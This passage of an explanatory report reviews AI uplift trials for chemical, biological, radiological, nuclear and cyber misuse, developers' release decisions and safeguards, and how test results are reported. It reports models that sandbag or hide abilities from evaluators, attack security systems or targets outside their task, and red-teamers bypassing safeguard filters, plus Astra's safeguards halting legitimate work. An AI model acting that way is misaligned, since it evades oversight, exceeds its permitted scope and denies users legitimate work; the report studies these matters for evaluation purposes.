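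The result does rule out large absolute gains. If the trial were repeated with similar people and the same models, the completion rate with models would plausibly be between 2% and 13%, and the improvement over the internet alone would be very unlikely to exceed seven percentage points. Access to the best models in mid-2025 therefore did not enable even a quarter of novices to complete this work in eight weeks.

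A doubling remains possible, however, and so does a substantial reduction. Which possibility matters more depends on the threat. A rise in the success rate from 7% to 13% might never produce an extra success if only a handful of people ever tried to build a weapon, but it could produce dozens if hundreds tried. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the study, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people should not dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded.

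The percentages also don't measure the chance of making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, used harmless organisms, and let participants do each task separately, without carrying their own products from one to the next. A real attacker would face more obstacles. A model might help with some of them, but the trial did not measure that help.

### Novices at the computer

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with a scientific or technical background and some programming experience did the longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, with or without access to models.

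The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large effect, and it appeared on seven of the eight task sets.

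Novices' scores on SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting (VCT) rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with access to models, above the 22% that experts scored with the internet. On SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. The largest gain was in designing DNA fragments, from 16.7% to 77.8%. Experts still scored higher on ordinary molecular biology, at 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

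Yet the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. On the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early because some participants had found questions from it online, so the novices' advantage may not be real.

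The task set that showed no uplift was a long virology design problem, on which participants without models scored slightly higher than those with them (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what a model could add, since participants no longer had to find the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the scores on this task are less reliable than the others.

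The study has several limitations. Most of the question sets depend on the same ten people, and the large number of answers they gave doesn't make up for having so few participants. Some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than a typical beginner would. Participants also necessarily knew whether they were using a model, and those working without one may have put in less effort. A difference in effort seems unlikely to explain all of the rise from 5% to 28%, but it could have inflated the result.

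The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, so it shows that few complained but does not measure how often the models refused or whether they would have helped with a real attack.

### Attack plans in four hazard classes

Amazon's study is the largest of the three and the only one to cover all four CBRN hazards. Gupta and colleagues report 527 participating "red teams" of one novice each, although the group sizes in their table add up to 531. Every participant received a scenario about an attacker with a set budget, which was $7,500 for most hazards and $75,000 for nuclear smuggling.

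Each hazard had three groups, with 35 to 49 people in each. One group wrote plans in a six-hour session with only the internet. Another wrote them with Amazon's unreleased model. The third wrote plans with the internet, then came back for a four-hour session to revise them with the model.

Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. If their scores differed too much, another expert joined them. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if new and revised plans both improved significantly and by at least 10% of the scale. Only radiological attacks met this standard, with a result they describe as slightly above the threshold. The model improved the practical side of existing chemical plans but not their science. It provided no material uplift for biological or nuclear plans.

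Experts had also rated the model's instruction at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. The chemical and radiological ratings were almost identical, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count.

The revision comparison had no group that revised plans without the model. Participants who revised their plans had four extra hours as well as the model, so some of the improvement may reflect a second day's work. This would make the study too likely to find uplift in revised plans, but the requirement that plans written from scratch also improve offers some protection.

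For the hazards where the study found no material uplift, the greater concern is that it may have missed a real effect. Suppose participants' grades have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the model improves plans by 10 points. A single comparison between the biological groups, of 49 and 90 people, would have about an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. Correcting for 25 comparisons would lower that chance to about 39%. The correction guards against false positives, but it means that a finding of "no material uplift" is much weaker than a finding that the model gives no uplift at all.

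The estimates also depended on which experts made them. For biological plans with model assistance, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and security specialists put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure to judge whether plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. By the security specialists' estimates, biology would have passed the study's 4% threshold for casualties and missed its 26% threshold for successful delivery by one percentage point. Some of this uncertainty will remain in any study of this kind, because nobody can carry out the plans to see who was right.

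### Why the laboratory and computer results differ

The obvious explanation is manual skill. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to a trade that people learn by working beside someone experienced, and notes that even moving small amounts of liquid takes practice. Active Site's trial partly supports this. So few participants passed the opening test of liquid handling that the organisers relaxed the requirement on the second day. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show movements instead of only describing them.

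But manual skill does not fit the pattern of results across tasks. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and the model group had its clearest advantage there. Novices struggled far more with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right fragments and reagents. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is poor protection. These SecureBio scientists drew on their own experience, not a trial, but the cell results are consistent with their argument.

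Wrong advice from the models explains the DNA results better. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. The internet group did better on only one of the 22 steps, completing the DNA task. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

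In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and they concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. A mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model recommended the correct fragments and method.

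Errors also have worse consequences in a laboratory. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who used models and said they were completely confident were right only about 45% of the time. Such a mistake loses one mark on a multiple-choice test, but in a laboratory it can waste days of work, and a novice may not be able to tell whether the advice or their own handling was at fault.

Participants may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed culture might have helped. On the computer tasks, novices often scored lower than the model they were consulting, so they must have rejected or wrongly changed some correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models did better.

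That advice would have worked less well at Active Site, where the models were often wrong. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, though this is hard to interpret because those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Novices have little basis for judging which models to trust.

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the remaining gap. A novice can copy the model's answers on a question set and receive its score, but in a laboratory the user must carry out many steps correctly. The robot experiment by Liu and colleagues falls between the two. It succeeded in a real laboratory with a model that Active Site's participants could also use, but a commercial kit had already specified the method and materials, and a robot handled the liquids.

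Not all paper exercises show large gains. The biological plans in Amazon's trial did not improve enough to count as material uplift, even though writing them required no lab work. A plan is longer and less structured than an answer to a question, and a person with a day to search the internet may already write a fairly good one. Whether the work is physical or digital therefore doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

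Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. The upper limit of the odds ratio for Active Site's main outcome is about 3, and the lower limit for the computer tasks is 2.63. The intervals overlap only slightly, so the true effects could be equal only if each lay near the edge of its range. Small numbers do explain why Active Site could not detect a moderate benefit.

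The evidence points mainly to wrong advice and differences between the tasks, with lack of manual skill a smaller obstacle. This affects how long the laboratory result will remain useful. Better language models would have changed little if manual skill had been the main problem, but developers can correct inaccurate advice, and the reanalysis suggests that they have already begun to.

### People with some training

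People with intermediate expertise may benefit most from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of having a model, but it could test this on only one task, and its participants were all close to beginners.

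Hindustan Times reports that, in trials, people with doctorates who used Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than people who had only the internet. But every protocol still contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives. Counting only workable protocols would show no uplift, although a skilled user might be able to find and fix the last few errors.

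### Trials with 2026 models

There is very little evidence yet on how much the newest models help people. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small trial in which novices worked on paper with either Beam or Kimi K3, both open-weight models. The trial involved no laboratory work, so it cannot show whether the better advice from 2026 models leads to more successful experiments.

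How much a model appears to help also depends on whether it is compared with the internet or with another model. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam could help novices a great deal and still receive that rating if Kimi K3 helped them just as much. This is a fair way to judge what one release adds, but small increases can build up. If each of five successive models were 10% more helpful than the one before, and each developer considered 10% negligible, the last would be 61% more helpful than the original baseline.

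The gap between benchmark results and trial results has meanwhile widened. Reflection AI ran SecureBio's molecular biology test on 13 open-weight models, and all scored above 43%, compared with a reference score of 33% for human experts. The company cautions that such scores do not establish whether a model improves a user's work in the laboratory.

Torres says newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences, the kind of mistake that held back participants in the original trial. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. But in the six months that Active Site took to publish the original results, developers released four new frontier models with better biological capabilities.

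## Turning test results into a release decision

Developers rarely have an uplift trial of the model they are about to release. They usually have benchmark scores for every version, a few expert assessments and a planned launch date. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every model, so developers can use them to choose which models need expert attention. They then have to decide what to do if the experts can't give a clear answer.

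### Screening models before experts see them

In an invented example, developers test 100 models, 5 of which are hazardous. A benchmark flags 95% of the hazardous models and wrongly flags 30% of the others. Experts then examine every flagged model, recognising 90% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest.

hazardous models found = 5 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 4.3

The table compares this with a benchmark that catches only 60% of the hazardous models.

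| | Benchmark catches 95% | Benchmark catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Models sent to experts | 33 | 32 |
| Hazardous models found | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Hazardous models missed | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged at the end | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If experts examined all 100 models, they would find 4.5 hazardous ones on average. Screening with the better benchmark first would cut their work by two thirds and find only about 0.2 fewer hazardous models on average. If an expert assessment cost $100,000 and a benchmark run $1,000, screening would cut the total cost from $10 million to about $3.4 million.

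The experts perform equally well in both columns, but the weaker benchmark misses two hazardous models, so the experts never review them. Setting a low cut-off for the benchmark therefore makes sense, even if it causes many false alarms, because the experts can correct a false alarm but can't catch a hazardous model they never see.

A developer can also repeat a test that is cheap to run throughout training, when there is still time to act. On August 7, 2026, nearly four weeks before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out its Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, according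 to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Running the same benchmark again won't help if a model keeps scoring low for the same reason, such as poor instructions or deliberate underperformance. A developer might therefore ask experts to also examine the models that the benchmark cleared. With the weaker benchmark, these include two hazardous models. If the experts catch 90% of them, as they do elsewhere, the total missed falls from 2.3 to 0.5. But if the models also hide their abilities from the experts, who then catch only 20% of them, it falls only to 1.9. The second test adds little when both tests miss the same models, and its clean results may make the developer more confident that models the benchmark wrongly cleared are safe.

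Anthropic uses benchmarks to identify models that fall below its capability thresholds. For example, it concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because the model scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This inference is reasonable if the tests elicited both models' full capabilities and Mythos 5 had itself been properly assessed.

### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

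With the same invented numbers, a flag should change a developer's mind more than a clean result should. The scheme with the better benchmark flags 85.5% of hazardous models and 1.5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a model is hazardous by 57 (0.855 ÷ 0.015). A clean result divides those odds by only about 7 (0.985 ÷ 0.145).

If a typical model has a 5% chance of being hazardous before the tests, a clean result lowers that to under 1%. If the developer thinks a new flagship has a 50% chance, a clean result lowers it only to 13%, or to 32% with the weaker benchmark, while a flag would raise it to 98%. A clean result therefore gives developers less reassurance about flagships, the models they most need to judge, than about typical models.

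Two sets of results for Astra illustrate this asymmetry. Irregular found no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, but in OpenAI's own expert assessment the model broke into a hardened browser, and one genuine success was enough to show that it could.

In the other case, OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and placed security systems nearby as bait, to see whether they would attack those systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Astra attacked targets outside its task in the simulation that UK AISI published later in September. The tests differed, so both results can be correct, but OpenAI's test would have been a poor basis for saying that Astra stays within its instructions.

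However, a model's success on a test proves only that it can do what the test covered. In cyber security, the test can cover the dangerous act itself, because testers can check whether the model actually breaks into a browser. In biology, the test always covers either part of the attack or a harmless substitute. A complete test would require someone to make a real weapon, as Steph Guerra of RAND points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

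A developer that waited for proof of danger before adding safeguards would therefore wait indefinitely in biology. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* nevertheless requires safeguards when tests "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic adopted a stricter rule, under which a model also gets stronger protection if the company has not yet determined that it is far enough below the threshold. A test too weak to detect anything leads to a release without extra safeguards under Amazon's rule but leaves the safeguards in place under Anthropic's, which gives Anthropic a reason to improve the test.

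Under the stricter rule, some harmless models will get protections that slow down legitimate users. The rule also leaves the developer to judge how much evidence is enough to rule something out. Anthropic has since made that judgement more flexible. *Section 2*, a set of notes on its testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's February 2026 policy relies less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

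### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), while it was still evaluating whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for CBRN work. Some outside red-teamers also reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

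No single test determined Anthropic's release decision. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers ten kinds of evaluation, including the trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, expert red-teaming and virology tasks. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not established that they were necessary. The tests seem to have mattered more in deciding which model received those protections. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less than Opus 4 and did not approach the threshold, so Anthropic applied the new protections only to Opus 4.

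Anthropic released the model to customers with filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. At first, the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold concerns all CBRN weapons. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also protected the model's parameters with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, because a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without the filters. The company said it might remove the protections if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

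### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for its user, as High for biological and chemical hazards. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for a High rating.

The individual results were mixed. On free-answer questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%. On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than its predecessors. It answered four of ten very hard questions that SecureBio had selected because they depended on searching the literature, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven invited experts saw substantial potential for the agent to help graduate students and researchers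 moving in from other fields, but they also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced user by months.

OpenAI based its decision mainly on the trend. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it argued that a series of improvements can take a model past it even if each looks minor. This is a sensible way to deal with small increases that every developer in turn considers negligible. It also made the rating depend on OpenAI's assessment of the earlier models, which was itself uncertain. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating in almost the same words.

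The rating triggered safeguards that work much like the two-stage screen described above. A fast filter picks out conversations about biology, and a slower model judges whether an answer is dangerous. The fast filter caught 96% of biology content in testing, and the slower model caught 84% of the dangerous answers in a deliberately difficult set.

Red teams then tested the safeguards, and OpenAI changed the product in response. Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that the content was allowed. UK AISI found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of dangerous request, and OpenAI patched those too.

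*Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the precautionary rating. One OpenAI researcher, quoted by Fortune (2025), defended it more strongly, writing that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's Critical rating, on September 1, 2026, is the clearest case of tests that are cheap to run leading to better ones. Astra might have memorized some of the browser flaws in ExploitBench, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two unreported flaws while taking it.

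Expert assessments supplied the most direct evidence. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI changed its position from "cannot rule out" to finding that the model meets the threshold. It has made no comparable finding in biology, where experts can't watch a model complete the attack.

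OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cyber security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but if software is using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

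### Anthropic's models of 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It recently treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. For these models, a CB-1 rating leads to an established set of safeguards, and the harder judgement is whether they have reached CB-2.

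That judgement became difficult with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both levels though it had found only one crossed. The public model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times.

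The finding that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 remained below CB-2 rested mostly on red-team exercises. Participants found that the model lacked the strategic judgement and expert-level ideas that the threshold requires. This is weaker evidence than Astra's break-in because it is a negative result based on their opinions. A more skilled user might have got better ideas from the same model.

Comparing CB-2 findings over time also requires care because Anthropic has reworded the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version concerns whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. This seems to be a higher bar, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A model that substantially helped a competent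 team could have met the old threshold but not the new one.

The LessWrong essay proposes intermediate warning levels, set before testing, at which partial evidence would trigger specific measures. This would leave developers less room to reinterpret a result after seeing it. It would also let outsiders check whether a developer followed its plan, which is hard when the developer adds safeguards for a threshold it says the model has not crossed.

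### Amazon's retest

Amazon has published one of the few cases in which a developer found a hazard, tried to reduce it and tested again. The first report on this case, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026), describes a study with nearly 800 participants in which the model improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans. Amazon considered the model below its overall CBRN threshold but still added filters and monitoring for the relevant topics.

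A benchmark screen would probably have missed this. The automated tests that Krishna and colleagues describe cover biology and chemistry but not radiological weapons, and an automated test can select models for expert attention only in the hazard classes it covers. The model's virology troubleshooting score also gave no particular reason for alarm, since it was 29%, slightly below the older Nova Premier's 30%.

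Gupta and colleagues studied an unreleased Amazon model and found material uplift only for radiological attacks. Amazon added examples of the problem to the model's training and updated its content filters. It then repeated the test under the same criteria, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The retest's scores and number of participants are not reported, so it is unclear how far the hazard fell. The first result was only slightly above Amazon's threshold of 10% of the scale. If the true improvement had been exactly at that threshold, at least half of repeat studies would have fallen below it even if Amazon had changed nothing. Because Amazon retested after a high result, a lower second result was more likely by chance alone.

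Amazon could have addressed this by testing the original and modified models together, with new participants randomly assigned to each. New scenarios would also have shown whether the training had worked more broadly or only on the kinds of help the first study identified. The retest is still more informative than a list of safeguards, because Amazon checked the outcome with the method that had revealed the problem. It is reasonable evidence that the released model would help less with these plans, but weak evidence of how much less.

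### Has testing reduced harm?

Good evidence shows that tests lead developers to add safeguards and that red teams find weaknesses that developers then fix. No published study shows that fewer people have suffered attacks as a result.

For biological weapons, attack statistics are unlikely to show whether the tests worked, because even a decade without an attack would be weak evidence. Suppose that without safeguards there would be one serious AI-assisted attack every ten years on average. If the safeguards did nothing, there would still be a 37% chance (e<sup>−1</sup>) of no attack in the next ten years. It would take about 30 years without an attack to bring that chance down to 5%, and by then the models and the attackers would have changed greatly.

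The Irish Times describes a University of Cambridge study that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in combat operations and to design explosive devices. Most of the companies behind these models run safety tests, so the finding is some evidence against the tests' effectiveness. But dangerous-capability tests concentrate on CBRN and cyber attacks, so the finding may reflect what companies choose to test for more than whether the tests work. It also doesn't establish what the militants would have managed without the models.

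OpenAI says retrospective testing suggests that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested its own safeguards, and they were not in use during the attack. The attack also came from a test, so it counts as a harm caused by testing.

An uplift trial with three groups would better measure the benefit of safeguards. One group would have only the internet, one the unrestricted model, and one the released version. If the unrestricted model helped and the released version didn't, researchers could attribute the difference to the safeguards. They would have to adjust the filters to treat the trial's harmless organism as dangerous, since otherwise it wouldn't trigger the safeguards.

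OpenAI ran part of such a trial on ChatGPT agent. People with technical backgrounds outside biology answered long questions about making two biological agents, some with the safeguarded product and some without it. Those who used ChatGPT agent scored 5.8 points higher on one quiz and 0.9 points lower on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only large effects, and the published margins of error allow for gains of up to about 15 points on the first quiz and 11 on the second. No group had the unrestricted model, so the results can't show whether the safeguards kept scores down or the model would have helped little even without them.

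Even a successful trial of this kind would measure the hazard from only one model. An attacker who meets a refusal may turn to an open-weight model, in which case the safeguard has only delayed the attack. Developers could investigate, with law enforcement where necessary, whether users they ban for attempted misuse give up or go elsewhere. Cyber attacks are also frequent enough for statistical comparisons. If incident reports recorded which model was used, researchers could check whether attacks using a model fell after its developer strengthened its safeguards, and whether attacks using other models rose by the same amount.

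The most direct benefit so far may come from the flaws that models find during tests. OpenAI said it was reporting the two previously unknown flaws from Astra's browser test to the people who maintain the software. Once they repair a flaw and users install the update, attackers can't use it, whichever model they have. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a wider version of this, in which a US government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies that could prepare defences. Such reports would be useful in biology too, but preparing for a pathogen that a model can help make takes much longer than repairing a browser.

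## Who runs the tests, what is published and what the law requires

Most of the release decisions described above rested on tests that the developer ran itself or arranged. To judge how far to trust such a test, an outsider has to know who ran it, what access the testers had and how much they published. Some laws now require developers to disclose some of this information, but rarely specify which tests to run.

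### Four kinds of tester

The table describes the usual arrangements, though individual agreements vary.

| Tester | Version of the model | Safeguards | Time | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every version, including unfinished ones | On or off | Limited by the launch date | Decides for itself |
| Hired specialist | Usually one close to release | Off only if the developer agrees | Often a few days | Depends on its agreement with the developer |
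| Government institute | Released and unreleased ones, if the developer agrees | Often off | Varies | Depends on the agreement and on its own government |
| Independent researcher | The public product, or any open-weight model | On, unless the researcher removes them from an open-weight model | No fixed limit | Free, apart from hazardous details |

The developer has the best access to a model and the most to lose from a bad result. Outside specialists can test only what the developer gives them access to. For its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio had two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and OpenAI turned off the biological content filter in its API. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

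The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluators. But their companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) states that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, since UK AISI and university researchers also publish tests. The federation proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would weaken evaluators' incentive to please developers, but evaluators would still need developers to provide unreleased models.

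Government institutes can combine deep access to models with secret information about attackers. UK AISI tested the Astra models on its hardest cyber range with OpenAI's safeguards turned off, which no independent researcher could have arranged. Independent researchers can test many companies' products and publish without permission, as Marshall and colleagues did with 52 models. But they usually get access to a closed model only after its release, and they cannot always tell whether it lacks an ability or is refusing to use it.

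Companies differ in how much testing they allow. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded OpenAI highest for risk assessment because the company ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Anthropic had the highest grade overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index covers much more than testing, so a failing grade doesn't show that a company ran no tests.

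### What a reader needs to check a result

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 40% on a private virology test and is therefore safe to release. A reader cannot do much with that sentence. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 questions that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should answer, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For the virology test, a reader would want to know:

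- what misuse the test is relevant to, what score would have suggested danger or ruled it out, and what a typical question and answer look like;
- how many questions there were, how the developer marked them, who checked the marking criteria, and how well the graders agreed;
- exactly which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get its best performance;
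- the average or best score, its margin of error, the number of runs, and the results under any other conditions;
- how human experts did, who they were and how the developer recruited them, or what else to compare the 40% with;
- how the developer got from the score to its conclusion, what result would have changed its mind, what it expects of models in the near future, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

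The last group covers information that companies rarely volunteer, such as how long staff took to reach a conclusion and whether a colleague objected. A conclusion that staff reached in two days over a colleague's objections deserves less trust than one they debated for a month, even if the score is the same.

STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad benchmark. It also leaves out red-team exercises, and its advice on uplift trials is preliminary. For tests of AI agents, readers also need some record of the steps the agent took. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that checking the final result can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

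The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) notes that lowering a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its score, and that evaluators don't always report the setting. Better reports would show when two evaluators had tested different systems or used different procedures. But even full reporting can't establish that two tests measure the same thing, and a comparison of task scores may not carry over to safeguards, uplift or biological risk.

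When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Readers would still have to take the facts on trust, but they would no longer be relying on the developer alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, so that some details reach the public and others only a narrower audience.

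### How published reports measured up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers independently rated most of the benchmarks, and all three discussed the disagreements. They then invited the companies to object.

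Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report for at least one benchmark, another eight were satisfied only in part, and seven were not satisfied by any report, even partially. Individual benchmarks did worse than this combined record. The table counts full and partial satisfaction together.

| Benchmark in a model report | Criteria at least partly satisfied | Share |
|---|---|---|
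| o3: laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4: best-reported benchmark | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| o3: long questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: best-reported benchmarks | 5 of 19 | 26% |

An omission can change the meaning of a result, as it did in OpenAI's o3 report. The report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test that asked for a single correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models with its harder multiple-answer format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI named the format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only afterwards, so this looks more like a weakness of the test than an attempt to hide anything.

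Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts had taken the harder format of the virology test. Still, readers of Google's report could see that Gemini had improved, but not that it now performed at about the level of an expert. Google's report was the only one of the three to include labelled margins of error for the virology test.

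Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions were about facts or planning. With only 33 questions, a score of 50% has a sampling margin of about 17 percentage points either way.

No report gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion. Developers may have security or commercial reasons for withholding questions and elicitation details. Reed and colleagues suggest redacting the pathogen's name from an example question and letting a third party check the elicitation. Leaving out the results that would have changed the conclusion is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had internal thresholds for individual tests, and Anthropic published some of its own, but neither explained how several results would combine to raise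 a model's rating.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores measure how far ordinary practice was from the standard, not whether companies tried to follow it.

No one seems to have scored the reports on 2026 models in a comparable way. OpenAI's report on Astra gives thresholds for its main laboratory tests and enough detail to calculate the effect of refusals, which suggests some progress. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But critics pointed out in Fortune that the Astra report omits the number of questions in one test, which is among the easiest facts on the STREAM list to supply.

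The reporting problem extends well beyond chemistry and biology. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and finds systematic gaps in how publishers report them. The tool holds fewer than 18 results per model on average, so a reader comparing two models on a particular benchmark will usually find that at least one has no score.

### The rules at the end of 2026

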